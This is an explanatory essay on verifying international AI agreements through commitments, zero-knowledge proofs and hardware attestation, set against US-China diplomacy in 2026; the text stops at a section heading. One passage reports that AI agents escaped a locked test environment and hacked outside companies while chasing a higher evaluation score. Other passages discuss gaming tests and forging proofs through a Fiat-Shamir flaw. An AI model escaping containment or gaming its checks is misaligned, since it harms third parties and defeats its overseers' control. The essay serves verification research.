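# Trusted auditors and cryptographic proofs in AI verification

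## What would an AI verifier need to check, and what does each side fear?

AI verification means checking whether a company's or government's claims about its AI systems are true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as checking that the parties to an agreement follow its rules. The claims can concern how a developer trained a model, which safety tests it went through, where it runs, or how much computing power a country has and what it uses that power for.

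The prover makes the claim and holds the secret evidence, and the verifier wants to know whether the claim is true. A verifier that will not take the prover's word can rely on a trusted intermediary, a person or institution that sees the prover's secrets and reports only a conclusion. Or it can demand a mathematical proof, or a certificate signed by a computer chip, that is meant to make the intermediary unnecessary. How far these proofs and certificates can replace trusted intermediaries is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what the prover is claiming.

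### Models, fingerprints and signatures

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

In training, thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, repeatedly adjusting the model's weights until it does better on its training material. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, and a data centre that does this for users "serves" the model. Much the same chips can do both jobs, so a verifier cannot tell which is happening just by looking at the hardware. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations for dangerous capabilities test, for instance, whether a model can break into computer networks or help a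 novice make a biological weapon.

Three cryptographic tools recur in AI verification. The first is the hash function, which computes a short string, typically 256 bits, from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated string. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files that give the same string.

A commitment uses a hash to fix data without revealing them. The prover picks a random number *r*, computes *c* = H(*r*, *w*), where *w* is the weights, and gives the verifier only *c*. The prover cannot later claim that *c* came from different weights, and the verifier cannot work out the weights from *c*. Without the random number, a verifier that already held a candidate file, such as a stolen or publicly released model, could hash that file and check whether the result matched *c*.

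A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. The holder computes the signature from the message and the key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check shows who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true.

### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

Suppose that State A has a large AI industry and State B is its rival. Under an agreement between them, A has filed a fingerprint (a commitment) of the weights of its most capable model. A now tells B:

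1. The model that A serves in a particular data centre is the one whose fingerprint A filed.
2. That model passed agreed tests for dangerous capabilities.
3. No other large training run took place in A.

People who build verification equipment work with claims much like these. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo gives the examples that a set of chips serves a specific model that has passed certain evaluations, and that the chips do only inference, not training. Amodo is building a pilot system, so it has an interest in the field's success, but these are natural examples to choose.

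Claim 1 is about identity, and checking it takes no judgement, because the weights on the machines, hashed with *r*, either give the filed *c* or do not. The difficulty is physical, since A could compute the fingerprint from a copy of the filed model in one room and serve a different model from the next, or swap the model the day after the check. B needs a link between the hashed weights and the chips that answer users' requests, and the link has to hold between inspections. Developers also often compress a model's weights into a lower-precision number format before serving it. The compressed copy behaves almost identically but has a completely different fingerprint, so the agreement must say which versions A has to file.

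Claim 2 is about quality, so somebody must first choose the tests, set the pass mark and decide how hard the testers should try to draw out an ability that the model does not show at the first attempt. After that, "the filed model scored below the limit on this set of questions" is a statement about a computation, and B can in principle check it as strictly as claim 1. But a low score does not by itself show that the model is harmless. The brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, concludes that current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings cannot reliably verify those workings to other parties. It does list compliance with evaluation protocols as something that parties can verify now or soon. This is why A, in the example, claims only that its model passed the tests, not that the model is safe.

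Claim 3 says that something did not happen. A single hidden training run would refute it, and B cannot confirm it by inspecting data centres unless it knows that there are no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main challenges of the field. Cryptography alone gives little help here. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Such a proof is roughly what B would want for the first two claims, but it cannot rule out a training run in a building that B has never heard of.

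The agreement also has to define "large" as a number of arithmetic operations and say whether two half-size runs at separate sites, later merged, count as one. Amodo's inference-only claim is similar to claim 3 but narrower, because it concerns only chips that B already knows about. To find chips it does not know about, B can best rely on the fact that computing power is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that frontier training needs enormous amounts of computing power, that large clusters are detectable, and that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But a developer can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, as the board also notes, and a claim about training runs "in A" would then be true but worthless to B.

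Other rules that rivals might adopt break down into the same kinds of claim. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that states could agree to keep their models' written reasoning open to monitoring and not to develop frontier models that reason in a form people cannot read. Verifiers could check the first commitment by testing known models, but the second is another absence claim, because they would have to establish that no state is developing such a model.

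The three claims also depend on one another. Claim 2 is useful only if claim 1 is true, because tests of a different model aren't evidence about the one A serves. If claim 3 is false, the other two can be true but irrelevant, because A has a stronger, untested model elsewhere.

### Cheating and spying

B fears that A will cheat. A might file the fingerprint of a compliant model and serve another, or do the forbidden training at a site it never listed. It might also cheat without technically breaking the rules. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, observes that a prover who knows the tests in detail can "teach to the test" and produce a system that passes them while defying their intent.

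A fears that B will use the check as cover for theft. The most obvious target is the model weights, which are very expensive to produce but can be copied in an afternoon. A also has to protect its training methods, its customers' data, perhaps military work, and the physical weak points of the data centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that disclosing even a site's location or computing capacity could inadvertently reveal other strategically sensitive information. It describes this problem as the "transparency-security tradeoff". The more B sees, the surer it can be, but the more A has exposed.

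Companies today mostly settle this tradeoff by revealing little. According to Harack, developers generally give outside evaluators "black box" access, which lets them ask a model questions and read its answers but not inspect the weights, algorithms or training data. State A would be comfortable with this arrangement, but State B would have to take A's word for claim 1, and claim 3 would go unchecked.

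B has secrets as well. Harack's example is a test of a model's insight into biological weapons, and the test may itself have to contain such knowledge to work. Similarly, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the US and Chinese agencies involved, reports that a US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of frontier models, out of concern that public thresholds could reveal sensitive information about cyber operations. B therefore wants to hide its tests until they have finished, while A wants to inspect them before they run on its model.

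### What "trust" covers

A and B's trust in an inspector involves at least five separate things, and an arrangement can provide some but not others.

A verifier must first be competent, because even an honest inspector is no use if they would not notice a doctored model. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, where the bodies that know how to test frontier models are not the ones with the power to act. In the United States, the largest pool of government testing expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is not a regulator and has no control over the release of models. China, by the same account, has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

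Honesty means reporting what one found. An inspector needs both honesty and competence, because a competent inspector can lie for money or under threat, and an honest one can be fooled.

Secrecy means that verification reveals nothing except the agreed conclusion. Harack thinks people are badly suited to this because they notice many things and remember them. Both sides can read every byte of a piece of code and satisfy themselves that it keeps and sends only what the job requires, but "no such guarantees are possible with human inspectors." The argument is strong, but it covers only the code. A and B then have to ask about the people who built and house the machine it runs on, rather than about inspectors.

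An honest inspector may still not be neutral, since a slanted report can consist entirely of true statements. Inspectors choose which sites to visit and how to interpret ambiguous results, so one who favours B can find grounds for suspicion of A wherever the evidence is unclear. A therefore has reason to fear inspection even if it has kept every rule. The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds hardware-based checks particularly attractive where the parties struggle to identify a third party they all trust.

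The last part is continued access. A can admit inspectors in the first year and refuse them in the second, and even the most honest inspector then has nothing to report. Asia Society notes that CAISI's agreements with the leading US laboratories are all voluntary, and in June 2026 officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the new executive order took effect. Cryptographic proofs do not solve this problem, because the prover can stop sending them.

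### The diplomacy of 2026

The example is hypothetical, but the United States and China have begun to talk about AI risk, and staff at the leading AI companies have asked for the tools needed for an agreement to slow down.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed. Asia Society says this happened because the channel was staffed mainly by generalist diplomats without technical capacity or authority over frontier models. A summit in Beijing in May 2026 produced a new dialogue.

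On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, which matters for any claim that rests on test scores. A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked Washington to back joint work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think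 tank, has since recommended that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Any agreed pace would depend on something like claim 3, because each side would have to believe that the other was not secretly racing ahead.

The two governments have discussed a less ambitious system, in which each would notify the other of AI incidents that might affect national security, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) noted that it was unclear which agencies would run the system or what would trigger an alert. The article also described a near miss in the spring, when, according to its sources, US forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship based on an intelligence report that turned out to contain a chatbot's error.

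Trump and Xi approved the incident channel at the White House later that month, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these measures include no enforcement or verification and classes them as confidence-building, short of arms control. An incident channel relies on self-reporting, so if one side sends no alert, the other cannot tell whether there was no accident or whether one was concealed.

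The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The account from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called more generally for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no undertaking about military operations. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent's version is an absence claim that would be hard to verify, because it means that no machine anywhere in either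 country's armed forces may start a major operation by itself.

The US and China kept competing around the time of the meeting. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

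Researchers have gone further than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November by a group of Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), examines how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that each could check through oversight, proofs or infrastructure. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

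## How does a zero-knowledge proof about an AI model work, and what does it still assume?

State A's first claim is that a data centre serves the model whose fingerprint A filed. A could support it by letting an inspector hash the weights on the machines, but a zero-knowledge proof lets A support this kind of claim without showing anyone the weights. A and B first agree on the predicate, the exact yes-or-no condition that the proof establishes. For claim 1, it might be "the weights behind commitment *c*, given this prompt, produce this answer." A then runs a computation on its secret data and gives B the result, along with a proof that the result is correct.

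An honest prover can always make a proof that passes. A prover with a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing, which cryptographers call soundness. The verifier learns nothing about the hidden data except that the predicate holds. *ZKLLMPOT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents zkLLMPoT, a recent system whose parts are typical. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that most provers for large models combine the same two parts, a protocol called sumcheck and a separate commitment scheme.

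### From weights to equations

AI chips calculate with low-precision decimals and round at every step, but the proof requires exact arithmetic. The prover therefore multiplies each weight by a fixed scale and rounds down to a whole number. At a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.1237 becomes 123. These integers belong to a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*, where results wrap around to 0 after *p* − 1. If *p* is 101, then 60 + 60 = 19, and −1 equals 100. The prime in zkLLMPoT is about 2²⁵⁵.

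Fields are useful here because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If a prover sends a wrong polynomial, a verifier who tests it at a random point of a very large field will almost certainly catch the error.

The prover next commits to the integers. With an ordinary hash commitment, B could check the weights only by seeing the whole file. A polynomial commitment treats the table of weights as values of a polynomial, and the prover can later "open" it at a single point, proving the polynomial's value there and keeping the rest hidden. zkLLMPoT does this with points on an elliptic curve, which one can add together and multiply by whole numbers. Each position in a row of weights has its own public point *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, and the commitment to the row *m*₁, *m*₂, … is

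*C* = *m*₁*g*₁ + *m*₂*g*₂ + … + *ρh*

where *h* is one more public point and *ρ* is a random number that protects against guessing, as *r* does in a hash commitment.

### A sumcheck by hand

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum of inputs times weights. If the inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the hidden weights are 1, 2, 2, 3, the correct sum is 1·1 + 2·2 + 3·2 + 4·3 = 23. B does not have the weights, and for a real model it would not want to redo the arithmetic even if it did.

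Two binary variables (*a*, *b*) label the four positions, from (0,0) to (1,1). The polynomial *X* = 1 + 2*a* + *b* gives the inputs, and *W* = 1 + *a* + *b* gives the weights. Their product is *g*(*a*, *b*). A claims that the four values of *g* add up to 23, with all arithmetic modulo 101.

A first sums *g* over *b* only, which gives a polynomial in *a*: *g*(*a*,0) + *g*(*a*,1) = 5 + 9*a* + 4*a*². B checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, and they do, since 5 + 18 = 23. B then picks a random number, say 5, and evaluates the polynomial there, getting 150, which is 49 modulo 101. The claim about the sum of four numbers is now a claim about the sum of two, that *g*(5,0) + *g*(5,1) = 49.

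In the next round A sends *g*(5,*b*) = 66 + 17*b* + *b*². Its values at 0 and 1 are 66 and 84, which add up to 150, again 49 modulo 101. B picks another random number, 8, and substitutes it for *b* to get 266, or 64 modulo 101. B now has to check that *g*(5,8) is 64. B works out *X*(5,8) = 19 from the inputs, and A opens its commitment to show that *W*(5,8) = 14. Their product is also 266, so B accepts.

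Now suppose that A claims a sum of 24.

| | True claim: 23 | False claim: 24 |
|---|---|---|
| A's polynomial in round 1 | 5 + 9*a* + 4*a*² | 6 + 8*a* + 4*a*² |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 18 = 23 | 6 + 18 = 24 |
| Its value at B's random number, 5 | 49 | 45 |
| A's polynomial in round 2 | 66 + 17*b* + *b*² | 62 + 21*b* + *b*² |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 66 + 84 = 49 | 62 + 84 = 45 |
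| Its value at B's random number, 8 | 64 | 92 |
| *X*(5,8) × *W*(5,8) | 64 | 64 |
| Result | B accepts | B rejects |

A cannot send the true polynomial in round 1, because its values add up to 23 rather than the total A claimed. A has to send a different polynomial of degree 2, which can match the true one at no more than two of the 101 possible points. Unless B picks one of those points, A starts round 2 with a false claim and faces the same problem. Over two rounds, A's chance of convincing B of the false total is at most 4 in 101.

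With *n* variables and polynomials of degree *μ*, the bound is *μn*/*p*. The longest sumcheck in zkLLMPoT covers about eight million terms in 23 rounds, and doubling the number of terms adds only one round. Because zkLLMPoT uses a much larger prime, the chance that cheating goes undetected in any one sumcheck is below 2⁻²⁴⁸. B can test a whole matrix product at once by using a random combination of rows and columns, so it doesn't need a separate sumcheck for every entry.

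In this basic protocol, A's messages would leak information about the weights, so Liang and colleagues specify random masks for both the round polynomials and the commitments.

### Lookup tables and the chain of layers

Between the matrix products, a network applies functions that are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. One is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. For these functions, the prover and verifier use a public table of every permitted pair of input and output. For whole numbers from −2 to 2, the ReLU table would hold (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). A prover that left −1 unchanged would need the pair (−1, −1), which is not in the table.

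A real model performs millions of such steps, so the prover checks them together. The verifier picks a random *r* and merges each pair into one number, input + *r* × output. It picks a second random number *β*, and the prover uses sumcheck to show that

Σᵢ 1/(*β* + *s*ᵢ) = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ/(*β* + *t*ⱼ)

where the *s*ᵢ are the merged pairs that the prover used, the *t*ⱼ are the merged entries of the table, and *m*ⱼ counts how often the prover used entry *j*. A pair from outside the table adds a term on the left that the right side can match only by a rare coincidence. B has to compute the table itself, because a prover who could choose the table could choose the function.

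Models use exponentials to turn scores into probabilities, but a single lookup table for them would be impractically large. zkLLMPoT splits the exponent into digits, looks up each digit in its own small table, and multiplies the results, which works because e^(*x*+*y*) = e^*x* · e^*y*.

The prover then works backwards from the model's output. The sumcheck for the last layer leaves two claims, each about a single point. One is about the layer's weights, and the prover settles it by opening the commitment. The other is about the layer's input, which is the output of the previous layer, so the prover repeats the procedure for that layer. B checks that the two claims match wherever two layers meet. The last remaining claim is about the prompt, which B already has.

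In the proof described so far, B must be present to send random numbers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to remove this requirement, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The prover computes the "random" numbers itself by hashing the messages it has produced so far. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check later, including third countries that took no part in the exchange.

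### What different proofs certify

The same proof techniques can establish different claims. An inference proof shows that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. Older systems for language models prove one pass through the network, and newer ones cover a whole generated answer. Neither kind proves anything about how the developer obtained the weights, or about answers the developer provided without a proof.

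A proof of training steps shows that each weight update followed the declared procedure on committed data. Xia and colleagues describe a system that combines the proofs of single steps into one proof for a whole run. They also list a narrower type of proof, which shows that a developer limited the influence of each training example and added the noise it had promised, to protect the privacy of the people in the data. Proofs of training cover only the runs they describe, so they don't help with claim 3.

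zkLLMPoT proves a property of a finished model. Its name suggests a proof of training (the "PoT"), but it leaves the training process out. The auditor first fixes a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores. The developer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor choose the test texts. The developer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights get the stated score. The score can measure how well the model predicts specialist text, how differently it treats two groups, or how often it refuses harmful requests.

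Because A commits before it sees the questions, it cannot tune the model to them, which answers part of Harack's worry about teaching to the test. A could still train for the general type of test. A also sees the questions once B sends them, so B needs new ones each time and cannot use this design for a test whose contents must stay secret. The score can also reveal information about A's training data. A model that predicts a text unusually well has often seen it in training, so a rival could choose test texts to probe what A trained on.

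Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a wider guarantee of a model's safety, origin or fitness for use. They also got their measurements by adding up separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers rather than running one complete audit, so the evidence that the design works as a whole is less developed than the design itself.

### Applying a proof to claim 1

B needs inference proofs to check A's first claim, that A's customers are getting answers from the filed model. A property proof would show only that the model gets a certain score, and a training proof would show only how A made it.

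Proving every answer would take far too much computation today, so B would demand proofs for only a random sample. A would have to record a hash of each answer before B picked the sample. Otherwise A could use the right model only when it knew B was checking, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to cut emissions during tests. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a similar design, Immaculate, in which the operator proves a random sample and links the remaining answers in a chain of hashes. If A used a different model for 1% of requests and B checked 300 random ones, A would escape detection with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

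The predicate must also account for randomness, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. A has to commit to its random numbers in advance. Otherwise, it could often pass off another model's answer as an unlikely but possible answer from the filed one. The fingerprint A filed is a plain hash of the original weights, while the proof uses a polynomial commitment to an integer copy. Unless A files that commitment too, and somebody establishes that it and the hash belong to the same model, B has a valid proof about a model A never filed.

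Even then, B would know only that the filed model can produce the recorded answers. Tying those answers to particular chips takes other tools.

### What B still has to assume

The integer copy is one source of doubt. All the provers that Xia and colleagues measured require the developer to convert the model to integers or fixed-point numbers first. A's customers would normally get answers from the original, which rounds differently, so the two versions will sometimes choose different words when two candidates have almost the same score. B can either tolerate small mismatches, which gives A some room to serve a slightly altered model, or insist that A serve the integer version. Rounding matters less for a property proof, because the result is a total over many words. Liang and colleagues cite a case where extra training on biomedical text cut a model's average prediction error from 1.32 to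 0.99, a change much larger than the effect of their rounding.

B must also trust the circuit, the list of equations that represents the model. A valid proof guarantees only that some hidden values satisfy those equations. If the programmer left out an equation, a prover can satisfy the others with values that no honest run would produce. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) similarly notes that a certificate for a formal specification does not prove that the specification was the right one. B's engineers can read the circuit before the agreement takes effect, and they should probably write their own verifier program, which is much smaller than the prover.

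Such mistakes are common enough to plan for. Engineers have found soundness bugs in proof systems already in use, many of them in cryptocurrencies, where a false proof can let someone create money. Missing equations are one frequent cause. Another is a Fiat–Shamir step that leaves some of the prover's messages out of the hash, so that the prover can work out a challenge before choosing those messages. In the small example above, if A knows that the first challenge will be 5, it can claim a sum of 24 and send 28 + 65*a* + 4*a*². The values at 0 and 1 are 28 and 97, which add up to 125, or 24 modulo 101. The value at 5 is 453, or 49 modulo 101, which matches the true polynomial. A can then answer every later challenge honestly, and B will accept the false sum.

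Some proof systems also need an honest setup. Someone generates public parameters from a secret random number and must then destroy the number, because anyone who keeps it can forge proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore include a transparent setup, which uses no such secret, as a criterion for choosing a system. If A and B used a system that required a secret, they could generate the parameters jointly, so that forging a proof would take both sides' secret contributions. B would then have to trust only that it had destroyed its own.

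### How hard are the hard problems?

The commitment in zkLLMPoT fixes the weights only if A cannot solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the number *k* for which *g*₂ = *kg*₁, given two points *g*₁ and *g*₂ on the curve. Suppose A found out that *g*₂ = 5*g*₁. It could add 5 to the first weight in a row, subtract 1 from the second, and get the same commitment, so it could change the model after committing to it. The weights would stay secret, because *ρ* hides them even from someone with unlimited computing power, but B would start accepting false proofs.

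Nobody has proved that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that cryptography relies on problems that experts only suspect are hard. That suspicion has become somewhat more doubtful this autumn.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that solving Boolean satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false for *n* variables makes a logical formula true. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a method that solves a standard version of the problem in a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

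The claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has little practical bearing on zero-knowledge proofs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in any computer's memory. By his account, the refutation does remove the premise of every result that assumed the hypothesis to show that some other problem is hard. The soundness theorem for zkLLMPoT does not depend on the hypothesis, because it assumes directly that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. The hypothesis also concerned the worst case, while cryptography needs problems that are hard for randomly chosen keys. It never guaranteed that discrete logarithms were hard, and refuting it does not provide a way to compute them.

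On 2 December, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency called for an immediate move to newer encryption after private warnings from the companies (Sabin 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook 2026) discusses still unconfirmed rumours of an attack on discrete logarithms.

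Outsiders may not learn of a cryptographic break soon. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes press reports that the leading US laboratories have paused their work on breaking encryption at the government's request. The laboratories have not published everything they found. This is a problem for B because the state with the most advanced AI is both the prover whose claims B most wants to check and the one most likely to discover a break first, and it would have a strong reason to keep the break secret.

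Quantum computers also threaten this assumption, possibly sooner than many scientists had predicted, as Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reported in May. Proof systems that use only hash functions avoid elliptic curves, and Xia and colleagues consider them plausibly safe against quantum attack. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, argues that hashes also offer AI fewer patterns to exploit than structured lattices, the grid-like mathematical objects behind much of the new encryption. He has a stake in this claim because he co-invented a hash-based proof system and runs a company built on it, but his concern about lattices has some independent support. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographers' group CIRG, describes a new quantum attack on structured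 lattices. The attack is far from practical and, at the sizes in current standards, slower than older ones.

Both Ben-Sasson and the cryptographers' group recommend building systems so that users can replace one method with another. A and B could go further and require two commitments to the same weights, one using elliptic curves and one using hashes, with a separate proof for each. A would then have to break both methods to cheat, though it would also have to produce two proofs each time instead of one.

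## What does hardware attestation prove, and whom must you still trust?

In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, using a key that only that chip should hold, and B checks the signature. This ties the statement to a particular chip. A zero-knowledge proof looks the same whichever computer made it, so it cannot show B which machines serve A's customers. Attestation also takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the chip runs the model in the usual way and adds only some encryption and hashing. But B has to trust the chip, its manufacturer and, with today's hardware, whoever houses the machine.

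### From loaded software to a signed report

The software runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator. Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who want to rent a server without letting the company see their data. On current server chips, the isolated program is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator's software never receives, and it detects attempts by that software to alter the memory. Intel's version, TDX, works similarly.

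Remote attestation lets B find out from a distance what an enclave has loaded. While the virtual machine starts, a small separate processor on the AMD chip computes a measurement, which is a hash of the initial memory. It works page by page, and for page *i* it calculates

*d*ᵢ = H(*d*ᵢ₋₁, H(page *i*), address, type, permissions)

Each value includes the one before, so the last one depends on every byte and on the order of loading.

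The running program can then request a report of about one kilobyte. The report contains the measurement, the firmware versions, usually an identifier for the chip, and 64 bytes that the program can set to any value. The small processor signs all this with a key derived from the firmware version and from secrets burned into the silicon at the factory. The key is unique to the chip and changes when the firmware does.

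B needs evidence that the key belongs to a genuine AMD chip. AMD's root key signs a certificate for the key of a processor family, and the family key signs a certificate for each chip. B should keep its own copy of the public root key, because anyone who could get B to accept a false root key could forge all the certificates below it.

A valid signature shows only that the report came from a real AMD chip. B still has to compare the measurement with the value it expects, which it can calculate by building the same software from source. The two builds must be identical byte for byte, because a timestamp left in one file is enough to make the measurements differ.

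Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the guarantee must cover them too. Every Nvidia GPU has an identity key in its hardware, and five certificates link its reports to Nvidia's root key, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a remote party checks the processor's report together with the GPU's, and that the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the certificates and reports pass verification. A large model runs on many GPUs, which constantly exchange data. Nvidia's H100 generation encrypted neither the GPU's memory nor the direct links between GPUs, but its successor encrypts both, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

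### Attesting the filed model

To support claim 1, A and B would first agree on a program for serving the model. The chip measures only what it loads at the start, and the weights are loaded from disk later, so the program has to check them itself. It reads the weights and the commitment's random number into protected memory, recomputes the fingerprint, and stops if the result differs from the *c* that A filed.

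The program then generates its own signing key. B sends a fresh random number, and the program hashes it with *c* and the new public key and puts the result in the free bytes of the report. The random number prevents A from reusing an old report. The program then signs each answer, so anyone who has checked the report can check the answers too, and B can check all of them instead of a random sample.

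Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a working prototype of a similar scheme on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. It slowed common operations by less than 11%. Their protected program hashes the model and the other inputs, runs the computation, hashes the outputs and binds everything to the two chips' reports. It can also attest to training. Training data often do not fit into protected memory, and a cheating operator could swap records on the disk after an initial check, so the program hashes each record as it reads it. Training software picks records at random, so the program combines the hashes in a way that gives the same total in any order.

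Attestation also avoids two difficulties with zero-knowledge proofs. A does not have to convert its model to integers, and nobody has to show that a polynomial commitment and a plain hash were computed from the same weights, because the program hashes the file it serves.

But a measurement only identifies a program and doesn't show whether it is safe. Asad and colleagues point out that if the serving software contains a back door, the chip will accurately measure the back door along with the rest. If a mistake in the agreed program let A's staff send some requests to a second model, every report would still be valid. Reports would also remain valid if somebody took over the program after it had started, because the measurement describes only the starting state. B's engineers would have to read the serving program and the operating system beneath it, which is much more work than reading a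 zero-knowledge verifier. If a supplier kept its source code secret, they would know which file was running but not whether it did what the supplier promised.

The report also doesn't show whether the model is safe. If A filed the fingerprint of a dangerous model, attestation would confirm that A was serving that model. A could run the tests for claim 2 in an enclave too, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes for safety benchmarks, but the result would be only as informative as the tests. Attestation does little to verify claim 3, because B receives no reports from chips that A doesn't disclose.

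### The parties that B still trusts

Asad and colleagues, who work at Confidential.ai, a company in this business, list what a user of AMD's design must trust. The list includes companies as well as what security engineers call the "trusted computing base", meaning all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold.

| B relies on | B has to assume that |
|---|---|
| The chip maker | it put no back door in the silicon, guards its root keys and issues genuine certificates |
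| The chip's firmware | it has no flaw that an attacker can exploit |
| The cryptography | the memory encryption, the hash function and the signatures are all secure |
| Whoever physically holds the machine | they do not tamper with the running hardware |
| The program inside the enclave | it does what B thinks it does |

If GPUs are involved, B must also trust Nvidia. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies, which is a problem if State A is the United States. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain on enclaves, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for the processors they ship. If so, a secret US legal order might force them to hand over a chip's signing keys. The post calls this speculative, but a rival state would have to plan for it. If A were China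 and used Chinese chips, B would have the same worry about a Chinese manufacturer.

Firmware has already failed once. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who used only software to extract the secret behind the signing keys on the first generation of these AMD chips, which was enough to forge reports. A patch has since fixed the vulnerability that the attack originally used.

AMD's attestation signatures use elliptic curves and, like zero-knowledge proofs that use them, depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. A software proof system can switch to another method, but much of a chip's cryptography is built into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that owners may have to replace the hardware if such a method becomes obsolete. For a large data centre, that could mean replacing many thousands of processors.

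### When the prover owns the building

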